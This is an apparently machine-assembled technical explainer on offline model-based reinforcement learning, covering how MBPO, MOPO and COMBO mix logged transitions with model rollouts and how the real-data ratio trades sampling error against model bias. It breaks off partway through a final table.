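# Mixing logged data with model-generated rollouts in policy training: accuracy, coverage and the choice of ratio

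## How a policy is trained on logged data and a learned model

Offline reinforcement learning trains a program to make decisions from a fixed record of past ones, without letting it act in the environment while it learns. Researchers use it where live experiments are too expensive or put people at risk, as in medicine, driving and some kinds of robotics. Because the record usually has gaps, some methods also train a model to predict how the environment responds to actions. The program tries actions in this model and learns from a mixture of recorded and predicted experience. Researchers have to choose what share of the mixture is recorded.

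### Learning from a fixed record

Reinforcement learning breaks a task into steps. At each step the environment is in a state s, the learner takes an action a and receives a numerical reward r, and the environment moves to a next state s′. These four items make up one transition. One of the test tasks in *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) is a simulator of HIV treatment. The state holds the amount of virus, the immune response and counts of infected and uninfected cells. The action sets the doses of two drugs, and the reward is higher when the immune response is strong and there is little virus.

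A policy, written π, is a rule for picking an action in each state, often by giving each possible action a probability. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. With the common setting γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. The goal of training is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

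The logged data, D, is a fixed set of real transitions. The behaviour policy is whatever chose the actions in D. It might be a group of clinicians, an old controller or a half-trained program, and often nobody can write down the rule it followed.

Most methods in this area learn two networks side by side. One is the policy. The other is the critic, or Q-function, which estimates the long-run reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A single transition does not show the long run, so the critic learns from a target that contains its own estimate for the next state:

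target = r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the current policy would take in s′.

Suppose a logged step has reward 1 and the critic estimates the value of the next state s′ and action a′ at 50. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. If the critic's output for (s, a) is 48, the update moves it towards 50.5. This method, called bootstrapping, lets a program learn about long sequences from isolated steps, but the 50 is itself an estimate, and a′ may be an action that nobody ever took in s′. The policy then shifts towards actions with high critic values, and the next targets are computed with the shifted policy.

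In online reinforcement learning, the policy keeps acting in the environment while it trains. If the critic overestimates an action's value, the policy takes that action, the poor rewards enter the data, and later updates lower the estimate. Offline training lacks this correction, and the training losses can't replace it. The critic's loss measures how closely the critic matches targets built from its own output, and the two can both be wrong. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "zero-shot" for the strict version of the problem, in which one policy is trained offline and deployed without further adaptation. The paper also notes that many studies relax this by tuning their settings with trial runs in the target environment, without reporting the number of trials.

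### The training loop

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the modern form of the mixed procedure, model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), for online learning. With a fixed dataset D, it runs as follows.

The first job is to fit a dynamics model, a network that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward. The usual network outputs a Gaussian distribution, with a mean μ and a covariance Σ that both depend on (s, a). For the next-state part, training on D minimises

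(μ − s′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − s′) + log det Σ.

The first term is the prediction error relative to the variance the network predicted. The second term increases with the predicted variance, so a network cannot lower its loss by predicting enormous variance everywhere. Practitioners train an ensemble of these networks, each from a different random start and on different batches. Both MOPO and its successor *COMBO* (2021) train seven networks and keep the five with the lowest prediction error on 1,000 held-out transitions. In the offline setting, the networks are fitted only once because no new real data is collected.

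To generate a model rollout, the algorithm next picks a state from D at random and uses a policy to choose an action. It then picks one of the five networks at random and samples the next state and reward from that network's Gaussian. It repeats the action choice and the prediction from each new state, for k steps in all, and each step may use a different network. It stores these synthetic transitions in a second buffer, D_model.

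Rollouts are kept short because small prediction errors accumulate over long ones. On the D4RL benchmark, a standard set of offline datasets drawn mostly from simulated robots, Yu and colleagues used k = 1 or k = 5 for MOPO, although the tasks run to 1,000 steps. Short rollouts are possible because they start from logged states, which can be in the middle of a task, so the model never has to predict from the first step to the last. The policy being trained normally generates the rollouts. However, for two tasks whose goal differed from that of the recorded behaviour, the MOPO experiments used uniformly random actions inside the model because these worked better.

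The algorithm then draws a batch of training examples, taking each from D with probability f, the real-data ratio, and from D_model with probability 1 − f.

The batch updates both networks. Each example gives the critic a state, an action, a reward and a next state, and the same formula gives the critic's target whichever buffer the example came from. The reward and next state are true values in a logged example and predictions in a synthetic one. In both cases the term Q(s′, a′) is the critic's own estimate, so the targets are not exact even when every transition in the batch is real.

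In soft actor-critic (SAC), the learning algorithm that MBPO and MOPO use and COMBO builds on, the policy update uses only the state from each sampled transition, not the recorded action, reward or next state. The policy chooses a new action in that state, and the critic estimates its value. The accuracy of logged rewards and next states therefore benefits the policy only through the critic.

After a number of updates, the algorithm runs new rollouts with the updated policy, adds them to D_model and draws more batches. Without the new rollouts, D_model would contain only data from earlier versions of the policy.

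### From Dyna to COMBO

Learning from real and imagined steps together goes back to Dyna, which Richard Sutton described in papers from 1990 and 1991. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the original as storing both the model and the Q-function in tables. In each round, the agent learned directly from real transitions and indirectly from imagined ones. Janner and colleagues note that Dyna is the special case in which each rollout is one step long. People still build on the basic version. *Counter-Dyna* (2026), which trains controllers for heating and ventilation, alternates real episodes with batches of short rollouts from logged states and refits its model after every episode.

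MBPO replaced the tables with an ensemble of neural networks and an off-policy learner, SAC. It trains the policy mainly on short model rollouts that branch from real states, generating 400 rollouts for every real step. This much data allows 20 to 40 policy updates per real step, more than usually works for model-free algorithms (those without a dynamics model). On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC alone did after 3 million.

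The pseudocode in the MBPO paper updates the policy on the rollout buffer alone, and the table of settings has no entry for a real-data ratio. In later work, *On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lai, Shen and colleagues, 2021) states that MBPO fixes the real share at 5%, and the MOPO experiments run MBPO at the same value.

MOPO took this loop offline and added an uncertainty penalty. Online, a policy that exploits a flaw in the model soon meets the real environment, and the new data repairs the model. With a fixed D the flaw stays. MOPO therefore lowers the reward of each synthetic transition before storing it:

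stored reward = predicted reward − λ · u(s, a).

Here u is the largest predicted spread among the networks in the ensemble, and λ is a coefficient that the user sets, between 0.5 and 5 in the D4RL runs. Rewards in D stay as recorded. If u were an upper bound on the model's error and λ were large enough, the return computed with penalised rewards would be a lower bound on the true return. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the predicted spread is not guaranteed to bound the error. The penalty still greatly increased the return in one test, where the Ant robot ran straight ahead in the data and the new goal was to run at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO averaged a return of 2,531 with the penalty and 19 without it. MOPO kept MBPO's f = 0.05.

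In COMBO a conservatism term in the critic's loss takes the place of the reward penalty. Yu, Kumar and colleagues, in *COMBO*, compared MOPO's uncertainty estimate with the model's true error on two tasks and found that the one predicted the other poorly. Their alternative needs no uncertainty estimate. It minimises

β · (average Q on rollout pairs − average Q on logged pairs) + ½ · (average squared gap between Q and its target, over the mixed batch).

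The first part of COMBO's critic loss lowers the critic's values on state-action pairs from model rollouts and raises them on pairs from D. The conservatism coefficient β sets the strength of this effect. The second part is the ordinary critic loss. COMBO's usual ratio is f = 0.5, ten times MOPO's.

In COMBO, f and β are not independent, because changing f also changes the strength of the conservatism term. For a critic stored as a table, one round of training sets each entry to its ordinary target minus β(ρ − d)/d_f. Here ρ is how often the policy visits the state-action pair inside the model, d is how often the pair occurs in D, and d_f is the pair's frequency in the mixed batch, which equals f·d + (1 − f)·ρ when the current policy also generates the rollouts. A pair that the rollouts visit but D lacks therefore gets a penalty of β/(1 − f), which is 2β at f = 0.5 and 5β at f = 0.8. A pair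 that occurs in D but never in a rollout gets a bonus of β/f, which is 2β at f = 0.5 and would be 20β at f = 0.05. These figures are less exact for neural networks, where nearby pairs share parameters, but f still affects the strength of the term.

This recipe is still in use. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) changes how the dynamics model learns, but its algorithm still takes a "real data ratio f" as an input and draws batches according to it. *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the field's standard starting point as training a Gaussian ensemble, generating rollouts from logged states and combining them with the offline data.

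### What the real-data ratio fixes

The definition of f is a probability per example, and it has a direct reading in terms of the loss. On average over batches,

critic loss = f · (mean loss on D) + (1 − f) · (mean loss on D_model),

leaving aside any extra term such as COMBO's. So f is the weight on real evidence when the critic fits its targets. In practice the code often takes a fixed count from each buffer and does not toss a coin for every example, as in COMBO's description of an even split. The average is the same.

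At f = 1 the critic fits its targets only on logged transitions, and at f = 0 only on synthetic ones. Even at f = 0 the method still depends on what D contains, because the dynamics model is trained on D and rollouts start from states in D.

Lai and colleagues write β for the real-data ratio, while Yu and colleagues, in the COMBO paper, write f for the ratio and β for the conservatism coefficient. A β of 0.5 is easy to misread because it is a sensible value in both papers, but it means that half the batch is real in Lai and colleagues' paper and that conservatism is mild in COMBO. Below, f is always the ratio and β the conservatism coefficient, whatever letters the original paper uses.

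A second confusion arises because papers often describe the batch as a sample from D ∪ D_model, which on its own reads like a uniform draw from the pooled data. Under a uniform draw, the real share of the batch would depend on the sizes of the two buffers. With 250,000 synthetic transitions in the rollout buffer, batches would be about 4% real if D held 10,000 transitions and 80% real if it held one million. Setting f fixes the share regardless of buffer size, so a batch at f = 0.05 is 5% real in both cases.

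What buffer size still determines is how often any single transition comes up. The chance of drawing one particular logged transition, relative to one particular synthetic transition, is

[f / (1 − f)] × (size of D_model / size of D).

With the same 250,000 synthetic transitions and f = 0.05, each logged transition is about 1.3 times as likely to appear as each synthetic one when D holds 10,000 transitions, but only about 1/76 as likely when D holds a million. So if there are few logged transitions, each can appear more often than each synthetic one even when the ratio heavily favours synthetic data.

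### Batches and reuse

MOPO and COMBO both train on batches of 256 transitions. When the real fraction f is 0.05, a batch has about 13 real transitions and 243 synthetic ones. When f is 0.5, it has 128 of each.

A million updates is an ordinary length for a training run. Jackson and colleagues timed their implementations over that many updates, and a MOPO run took 14 minutes on one GPU and a COMBO run took 22. At f = 0.05, a million batches contain 12.8 million draws from D. Dividing that total by the size of D gives the average number of times each logged transition enters an update.

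| Real-data ratio f | Real transitions per batch of 256 | Average uses of each, D = 10,000 | Average uses of each, D = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12.8 | 1,280 | 12.8 |
| 0.5 | 128 | 12,800 | 128 |
| 0.8 | 204.8 | 20,480 | 204.8 |
| 1 | 256 | 25,600 | 256 |

The right-hand column is close to benchmark conditions, since several D4RL datasets hold a million transitions and the "medium-expert" ones hold two million. The column for 10,000 is closer to what a small clinic or a single robot might record. At that size, even with the 5% setting, the critic trains on every logged transition more than a thousand times, with the same reward and next state each time. Synthetic transitions do not repeat in this way, because the algorithm keeps generating new ones. If f stays at 0.5 when the dataset shrinks from a million transitions to ten thousand, the mix in each batch stays the same, but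 training reuses each real transition a hundred times as often.

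## What logged data and model rollouts each add, and what each gets wrong

A logged transition records what the environment did after one action in one state, so its reward and next state contain no model error. But when outcomes are random, a single transition is only one sample. If returns have a standard deviation of 1, an average over 100 cases typically differs from the true mean by about 0.1, and an average over 4 cases by about 0.5. Reusing logged transitions does not reduce this sampling error.

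The other limit is coverage, because D contains only the actions the behaviour policy took in the states it reached. If a clinic always gave its sickest patients the high dose, its records don't show how they would have done on the low one. Records from ten times as many patients at the same clinic would reduce the sampling error, but the low-dose outcomes for the sickest patients would still be missing.

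The theory in *COMBO* attributes only sampling error to critic updates on logged data and only bias to updates on model data. Model data has no sampling error in this account because the algorithm can generate enough rollouts to average out the noise. But the average converges to the model's prediction, which comes from the same finite dataset D.

### What rollouts add

Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, say that short rollouts from real states speed up learning partly because they add data, which allows more updates per real transition. Janner and colleagues tested whether the extra updates alone could explain the speedup. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they ran soft actor-critic with as many updates per real step as their method, MBPO, but without model data. This sped up learning slightly, but it was still much slower than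 with MBPO.

The other reason is that the current policy picks the actions in a rollout, so the synthetic transitions show the predicted results of what the policy does now. They include actions that nobody logged and the states that would follow. In offline training this benefit should grow with time, since the policy keeps moving away from the behaviour policy while D stays the same.

### An example with two actions

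Suppose the log contains 100 examples of action a in a given state, with a mean return of 1.0, and none of action b in that state. The dynamics model predicts a return of 1.5 for b.

A learner without rollouts has no evidence about action b. Its critic still assigns b a value, because a network gives an output for any input, but that value could be badly wrong. Model-free offline methods therefore usually keep the policy near the logged actions or lower the values of other actions. A learner trained this way picks a, while one that relies on its rollouts picks b.

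| True return of b | Return without rollouts (picks a) | Return with rollouts (picks b) | Effect of rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

If b is worth 2.0, the model is off by 0.5, but the learner still chooses correctly because only the ranking of the two actions matters. If b is worth 0.2, the critic overestimates it by 1.3, and no new data arrives to correct the mistake. The log, the model and the training losses are identical in both cases, so there is no way to tell during training which one holds. If these were the only two possibilities, trusting the model would raise the average return when the chance that b is worth 2.0 is above 4 in 9.

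An uncertainty penalty can change which action the learner picks, but it adds no information about b. A penalty of 0.3 lowers b's estimated value from 1.5 to 1.2, and the learner still picks b in both cases. A penalty of 0.6 lowers it to 0.9, and the learner picks a in both. To do better, the penalty has to be larger where the model's error is larger.

Changing the real-data ratio f does not change the estimate for b if the critic is stored as a table. Every training example of b is synthetic, so the critic would reach 1.5 whether f is 0.05 or 0.95. For a, which appears in both buffers, the ratio sets how far the estimate moves from the logged mean towards the model's prediction.

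### How error grows along a rollout

A rollout starts from a real state, but each later prediction starts from a predicted state, which is already slightly wrong and may be unlike anything in D. On a simulated running robot, *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* measured an average state error of about 0.03 at the start of a rollout and 0.14 after ten steps. Disagreement within the ensemble hardly changed over those steps, so checking each transition separately would have missed most of the drift. Models that work from images have more sources of error. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) describes how an error in encoding the image passes into the dynamics prediction and then into the decoded picture, growing as it spreads.

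Janner and colleagues put the cost of rollout length into a bound. Let η[π] be the policy's true return. Let η_branch[π] be the return from following the data-collecting policy in the real environment up to a branch point, and then the new policy in the model for k steps. Then

η[π] ≥ η_branch[π] − 2·r_max · [ γᵏ⁺¹·ε_π/(1−γ)² + γᵏ·ε_π/(1−γ) + k·ε_m/(1−γ) ].

r_max is the largest possible reward. The policy shift ε_π is the largest gap in any state between the new policy's action probabilities and the data-collecting policy's. The model error ε_m is the average gap between predicted and true next-state distributions when the new policy acts, measured at the time step where that average is largest. Both gaps are total variation distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

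The first two terms come from starting rollouts in states that the old policy visited. Their sum is γᵏ·ε_π/(1−γ)², which shrinks as rollouts get longer. The third term comes from using the model, and it grows in proportion to the rollout length k. The table uses rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.02 and ε_m = 0.01.

| Rollout length k | Policy-shift part | Model-error part | Total deduction |
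|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 1 | 396 | 2 | 398 |
| 5 | 380 | 10 | 390 |
| 10 | 362 | 20 | 382 |
| 50 | 242 | 100 | 342 |
| 69 | 200 | 138 | 338 |
| 100 | 146 | 200 | 346 |

Adding a step to the rollout improves the bound as long as γᵏ·ε_π is larger than ε_m, which in this example holds up to k = 69. But the deduction of 338 exceeds the highest possible return of 100, so the bound guarantees nothing here. It is useful for showing how the guarantee changes with rollout length, but the best length has to come from experiments. On Hopper, the best schedule lengthened rollouts gradually from 1 step to 15, and a fixed length of 1 kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but these trained a worse policy than short ones, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate to learn from.

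The version of the bound above also assumes that the model's error under the new policy is known, but normally only the error on the logged distribution can be measured. An earlier version uses the measurable error and adds 2ε_π as a worst-case allowance for the policy shift. Each extra model step then always adds more to the bound than it removes, so the best k is 0, meaning no model at all. To justify using the model, Janner and colleagues trained models on one policy's data and tested them on later policies. The error rose as the policies moved apart, but more slowly when the model had more training data. New data keeps the policy shift small in their online setting, but offline the behaviour policy is fixed, so the shift can grow throughout training.

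Bounds of this kind tend to be loose. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) derived one that separates error in the predicted reward from error in the predicted next state. It multiplies reward error by 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99, and next-state error by a factor that depends on how sharply the dynamics, the reward and the policy respond to small changes in the state. The bound held in all 525 of their test configurations, but it overestimated the return gap by a median factor of about 29 on one benchmark and 286 on the other.

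Short rollouts still contain some model error, because the critic that supplies the value of their last state has learned partly from synthetic transitions. Even with a perfect model, short rollouts can cause problems if the critic never trains on the states where they end.

### Why training favours the model's mistakes

Training moves the policy towards actions with high predicted values, so it favours actions the model overestimates. Many random errors would cancel out if the policy ignored them, but this selection prevents that. For example, if ten unlogged actions are all truly worth 1.0 and the model's predictions miss by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest prediction will average about 1.77, and the policy will pick that action. Researchers call this model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026) gives the usual account for offline learning: the model is unreliable outside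 D, and a policy that plans in the model will end up using those unreliable transitions.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another while the real environment ranks them the other way round, as happens in the two-action example when b is worth 0.2. The paper proves that this is almost unavoidable for finite sets of states and actions. Some small change of policy raises the predicted return and lowers the true one, unless the model and the real environment rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not avoid the problem.

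The size of these reversals is what matters in practice, and the paper bounds that too. With rewards between 0 and 1, let δ be the largest total variation distance between predicted and true next states, over all states and actions. Reversals larger than ε are impossible if the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is at most

H = [ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2.

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01 this gives H = 11. At γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100, and the same guarantee would need δ of about 0.0001. Learned models of robots are unlikely to be that accurate everywhere, so the guarantee is out of reach at common settings, though large reversals may not occur. Janner and colleagues found that predicted and real returns were highly correlated for a trained Hopper policy, and that the model tended to underestimate returns across their tasks. However, their policy collected fresh data throughout.

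Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of that fresh data in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*. They used DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains its policy only on model-generated steps. One agent collected its own data. A second agent started from different random weights and trained on the same batches in the same order, but never acted in the environment. A third could sample from all of the first agent's data from the start of training.

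In a small maze, only the agent that had collected the data reached the goal. The median location on its final route had 650 visits in the data, compared with 37 and 54.5 for the two offline agents, whose policies had led them to places the data barely covered. The offline agents also did worse on many of the 31 tasks, though in some, such as a simplified Space Invaders, the one with the complete data did well and learned faster. Giving the offline agents the first agent's dynamics model narrowed the gap in some tasks but did not close it, so model quality was only part of the problem. DreamerV3 has no uncertainty penalty or conservatism term, so these results are best read as showing what happens when offline training treats model rollouts as fully reliable.

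### Tasks that the data did not demonstrate

The benefit of rollouts should be clearest when the goal differs from what the behaviour policy was doing. The COMBO experiments include three such tasks. The first is the 30-degree run with the Ant robot from the MOPO experiments. In the second, the data came from policies learning to make a two-legged "halfcheetah" robot run as fast as possible, but the experimenters recalculated the rewards to reward jumping as high as possible. In the third, policies had learned to open a door with a robot arm, and the new task was to close it.

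Three of the four methods compared, COMBO, MOPO and MOReL, use a dynamics model. MOReL stops a rollout with a penalty wherever the model seems unreliable. The fourth method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), has no model. It trains its critic at logged states and lowers the value of actions that the log does not contain. The table shows average returns, except for the door task, where it shows success rates.

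| Task | Average logged episode | Best logged episode | COMBO | MOPO | MOReL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-jump | −1022.6 | 1808.6 | 5308.7 | 4016.6 | 3228.7 | 741.1 |
| ant-angle | 866.7 | 2311.9 | 2776.9 | 2530.9 | 2660.3 | 2473.4 |
| sawyer-door-close | 5% | 100% | 98.3% | 65.8% | 42.9% | 36.7% |

On the jumping task, COMBO's return was almost three times that of the best logged episode, while CQL's was lower than that episode's. The whole gap between the methods can't be credited to rollouts, because they also differ in where they apply conservatism. COMBO lowers values on state-action pairs from rollouts, while CQL lowers them on unlogged actions at logged states. According to the COMBO analysis, this usually makes COMBO less pessimistic about the logged states, which could by itself help on a new task.

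The other two model-based methods both beat CQL by a wide margin on the jumping task. They handle uncertainty differently from COMBO and from each other, so the rollouts probably contributed to the advantage. On ant-angle the advantage was small, and CQL also beat the best logged episode. A critic can do this without a model, because bootstrapping lets it combine good parts of different logged episodes. Rollouts alone were also not enough on ant-angle, since MOPO failed almost completely there without its uncertainty penalty.

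### Narrow and diverse datasets

The COMBO paper repeats an earlier observation that model-based methods tend to do better on diverse datasets and model-free ones on narrow datasets. In D4RL, the datasets that count as diverse are "random", which comes from an untrained policy, and "medium-replay", which holds everything a policy did on its way to moderate skill. Those that count as narrow are "medium", which comes from one moderately skilled policy, and "medium-expert", which adds data from an expert. The paper's scores, averaged over its three simulated robots, are as follows.

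| Dataset type | MOPO | MOReL | COMBO | CQL (no model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.2 | 38.8 | 21.2 | 17.7 |
| Medium-replay | 53.2 | 61.2 | 66.9 | 42.5 |
| Medium | 29.4 | 71.8 | 77.8 | 68.5 |
| Medium-expert | 43.9 | 85.9 | 101.5 | 90.7 |

This pattern may arise because a model that has seen many actions in similar states can learn what each action does, whereas narrow data shows it only one way of behaving. When narrow data comes from a good policy, there is also less to gain from trying anything else. MOPO fits this explanation well, since it beats CQL on both diverse types of data and does much worse on both narrow types. But MOReL is slightly ahead of CQL on medium data and not far behind on medium-expert, and COMBO beats CQL on all four types. Rollouts can therefore still be useful with narrow data, although some ways of using them seem to hurt performance. The scores for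 MOPO, MOReL and CQL come from their original papers, so differences in tuning may account for part of the gaps.

Chen and colleagues found a similar effect of narrow data in DreamerV3. Offline agents trained on only the second half of another agent's experience, when that agent was already skilled, did worse than agents trained on all of it. The second half contained good behaviour but little of what happens after a mistake.

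### How far a model can extend coverage

The model learns from the logged data D, so its rollouts contain no new observations of the environment. They can add the model's generalisations from D, including new combinations of things that D shows only separately. For example, if a log shows an empty robot hand moving only left in one half of a room and only right in the other, a good model should be able to predict both movements in both halves.

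*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current models predict the results of familiar actions in familiar states when the combination was rare or absent in training. The models learned from goal-directed behaviour in four simulated tasks and were tested on eight variants with many such combinations. Some models received the true state instead of an image, to separate prediction errors from vision errors. With true states, planning worked as well as before, or better, when the task involved only free movement. It got worse in every variant that required precise contact with objects, where prediction error often rose between 10-fold and 1,000-fold.

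An action in free space has much the same effect everywhere, so a model can learn the effect in one place and reuse it in another. During contact, the effect depends on the exact positions of the objects, so what the model learned from other combinations of positions may not carry over. Nam and colleagues show that reuse is possible in principle if each part of the next state depends on only a few variables and the data covers the combinations of those variables.

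Narrow data can also produce a model that ignores its action input. If the behaviour policy always takes the same action in some state, such a model fits the data from that state as well as one that uses the action. In the two-action example, it would predict the same return for b as for a. Nam and colleagues tested for this by swapping the action while holding the state fixed. The models' predictions changed least where the goal had most constrained the recorded behaviour. A rollout with an unlogged action can therefore show roughly what would have followed the usual action.

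A video model trained on a large dataset can generalise well enough for its rollouts to improve a policy. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a Minecraft agent called Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded play. The agent first learned to imitate the players, then improved through reinforcement learning on rollouts the model generated from recorded moments, with a penalty for moving far from the imitation policy. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of test episodes and found diamonds in 0.7%, which no earlier agent had done from offline data alone. Training on rollouts raised success rates above those of the imitation policy without any new recordings.

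In a separate test, the model could apply what it had learned about actions to other worlds, but only if it had seen video of them. Hafner and colleagues gave it videos from all three of Minecraft's worlds, but the players' actions from only one. In the other two, its image predictions still improved by 76% to 80% as much as they would have with actions from all three. When the researchers left out the videos of those two worlds as well, its predictions there were poor because it could not work out what the worlds looked like.

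Several methods try to keep the benefit of rollouts while staying close to the data. In online training, Frauenknecht and colleagues treat the model as more accurate in some states than in others, and end each rollout where the ensemble's predictions start to disagree. *In-Distribution Imagination* scores how similar the last few steps of a rollout are to stretches of logged experience, and ends the rollout when the two no longer resemble each other. This similarity score had a correlation of 0.94 with the true rollout error, compared with 0.31 for ensemble disagreement.

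Its policy experiments used 100 of the 1,000 available episodes, because standard benchmarks are often solvable without synthetic data. The filtered rollouts averaged 6.2 steps on the halfcheetah robot and 3.7 on Walker2d. On halfcheetah, cutting the data lowered the score from about 93 to 67, and adding the rollouts raised it to 88. The model made up for most of the missing data in this case, but the missing episodes came from the same behaviour policy as the ones that remained.

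*Generating Critic-Guided Synthetic Experience in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that bootstrapping the critic on imagined next states can make performance worse. Its method instead trains the critic only on real data, which keeps model error out of the critic's targets, and uses synthetic transitions only to improve the policy. The critic must still evaluate actions that may not be in the log, so the method also keeps those actions close to the data.

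When the logged data has none of the relevant observations, the direct remedy is to collect more real data. Chen and colleagues let their offline agents collect a small amount of experience with their own policies. An extra 10% was enough to match the online agent's performance in the tasks where the offline agent had fallen behind. When agents collected data only after the model's error on their own episodes became unusually high, they needed an average of 5.7% across the 31 tasks.

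## Working out a ratio from sampling error and model error

When no more real data is available, the remaining choice is how to weight the data against the model. Logged averages are noisy and model predictions are biased, but a weighted average of the two can have a smaller error than either. In the simplest case, a short formula gives the best weight.

### One unknown mean

Suppose a learner wants to know the mean return μ of one action in one state. The log holds n independent returns for it, with variance σ², and their average is x̄. The model predicts μ + b, where b is the model's bias. The learner estimates the mean as

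f · x̄ + (1 − f) · (μ + b).

The expected squared error of this estimate is

f² · σ²/n + (1 − f)² · b².

The first part is the noise in the real average and the second is the model's bias. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to f is zero, so f · σ²/n = (1 − f) · b². Solving for f gives

f* = b² / (b² + σ²/n).

With σ² = 1 and b = 0.1, f* is 0.2 at n = 25 and 0.8 at n = 400. The table shows the expected squared errors.

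| n | Best weight f* | Data only | Model only | Even split | Best blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.0400 | 0.0100 | 0.0125 | 0.0080 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 400 | 0.8 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.0031 | 0.0020 |

Blending helps most at n = 100, where the two sources are equally accurate and the best blend halves the error. At n = 25 and n = 400, the best blend has only 20% less error than the better source alone, and an even split has more error than that source.

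This calculation assumes that the model's error is independent of the noise in x̄, which is probably false because the model learned from the same log. In the extreme case, the model has fitted the same n returns, noise included, and predicts x̄ + b. The blend is then x̄ + (1 − f) · b, and the best f is 1 for any n, because the synthetic transitions only repeat the noise and add a bias.

A model can do better than this by drawing on data from similar states and actions. Suppose its prediction is half x̄ and half an average from neighbouring states. A blend with f = 0.2 gives x̄ a total weight of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the estimate depends more on the real data for that action than the nominal ratio suggests.

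The formula also needs the model's bias, b, which is hardest to measure when the model would be most useful. At n = 25 the standard error of x̄ is 0.2, twice b, so comparing the model's prediction with the logged average gives a poor estimate of b.

### A general bound for two sources

Domain adaptation is the study of how to train on plentiful data from one setting and make predictions in another. *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, by Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues, bounds the error of a classifier trained on a small dataset from the target setting and a larger one from a different source. The training loss weights the average error on the target data by f and the average error on the source data by 1 − f. In policy training, the logged transitions correspond to the target data and the rollouts to the source data.

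Their proof has two steps. It first shows that the weighted error differs from the error in the target setting by at most

(1 − f) · (½ · divergence + joint error).

The divergence measures how differently the two datasets are distributed. Any two classifiers of the chosen type disagree at some rate in each setting, and the divergence is twice the largest difference between those rates over all such pairs. The joint error is the lowest total error, summed over both settings, that a single classifier of that type can achieve. It is large when similar examples have conflicting labels in the two settings.

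The proof then bounds the gap between the weighted error on the training sample and its true value. With n_real target examples and n_syn source examples, this gap is proportional to

√( f²/n_real + (1 − f)²/n_syn ).

Sampling error is smallest when every example has the same weight, so that f, the target data's share of the total weight, equals its share of the pool. Moving f away from that value makes the training error a less reliable estimate of the true error.

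To test the theory, Blitzer and colleagues used a simpler expression that they could compute:

√( c · [f²/n_real + (1 − f)²/n_syn] ) + (1 − f) · G.

Here c is the complexity of the classifier, and G is the distance between the datasets, estimated by training a linear classifier to tell them apart. G is 0 if that classifier could not tell them apart and 1 if it separated them cleanly. The task was to predict whether an Amazon review was positive or negative, with clothing reviews as the target and reviews of other products as sources. As f varied, the measured error had roughly the same shape as the expression, and the f that minimised the expression also gave a low test error.

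The calculation for DVD reviews uses c = 1,600 and G = 0.715. With 1,000 clothing reviews and 2,500 DVD reviews, the expression is smallest at f = 0.53. With 25,000 DVD reviews, the minimum moves to f = 0.17 because the larger source dataset has less sampling noise.

If the source data is unlimited, the expression becomes

f · √(c/n_real) + (1 − f) · G,

which is a straight line in f. Its lowest point is at f = 1 when n_real is above c/G², about 3,130 reviews in this example, and at f = 0 when n_real is below that. Above the threshold, Blitzer and colleagues conclude, it is better to ignore even an infinite amount of source data.

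A dynamics model can generate as many rollouts as the computing budget allows, so this is the relevant case for policy training. But the all-or-nothing answer arises partly because the worst-case bound adds the sizes of the errors. In the single-mean example, independent noise and bias combine as squares, which is why the best weights were 0.2 and 0.8. Adding their sizes instead gives f · σ/√n + (1 − f) · b, and the best f jumps from 0 to 1 at n = 100.

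A more important difference between the two problems is where the real data comes from. In domain adaptation, the target examples come from the setting where the classifier will be used, whereas in offline training the logged data comes from the behaviour policy and success depends on what happens under the new one. Even a very large log can lack the actions that the new policy is likely to take, so rollouts can still be useful after the number of real examples passes a threshold.

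### What the ratio does at a single state-action pair

The ratio f applies to the batch as a whole. The share of real data at one state-action pair also depends on how common that pair is in each source. Let d be the pair's frequency in the logged data and d_M its frequency in the rollouts. If the critic is a table, the part of its loss that depends on this entry is

f · d · (Q − y_real)² + (1 − f) · d_M · (Q − y_model)²,

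where y_real and y_model are the average targets from the two sources. The best value is w · y_real + (1 − w) · y_model, with

w = f · d / (f · d + (1 − f) · d_M).

The weight w equals f only when the pair is equally common in both sources.

| Pair's frequency in the log, relative to the rollouts | w at f = 0.05 | w at f = 0.5 | w at f = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as common | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
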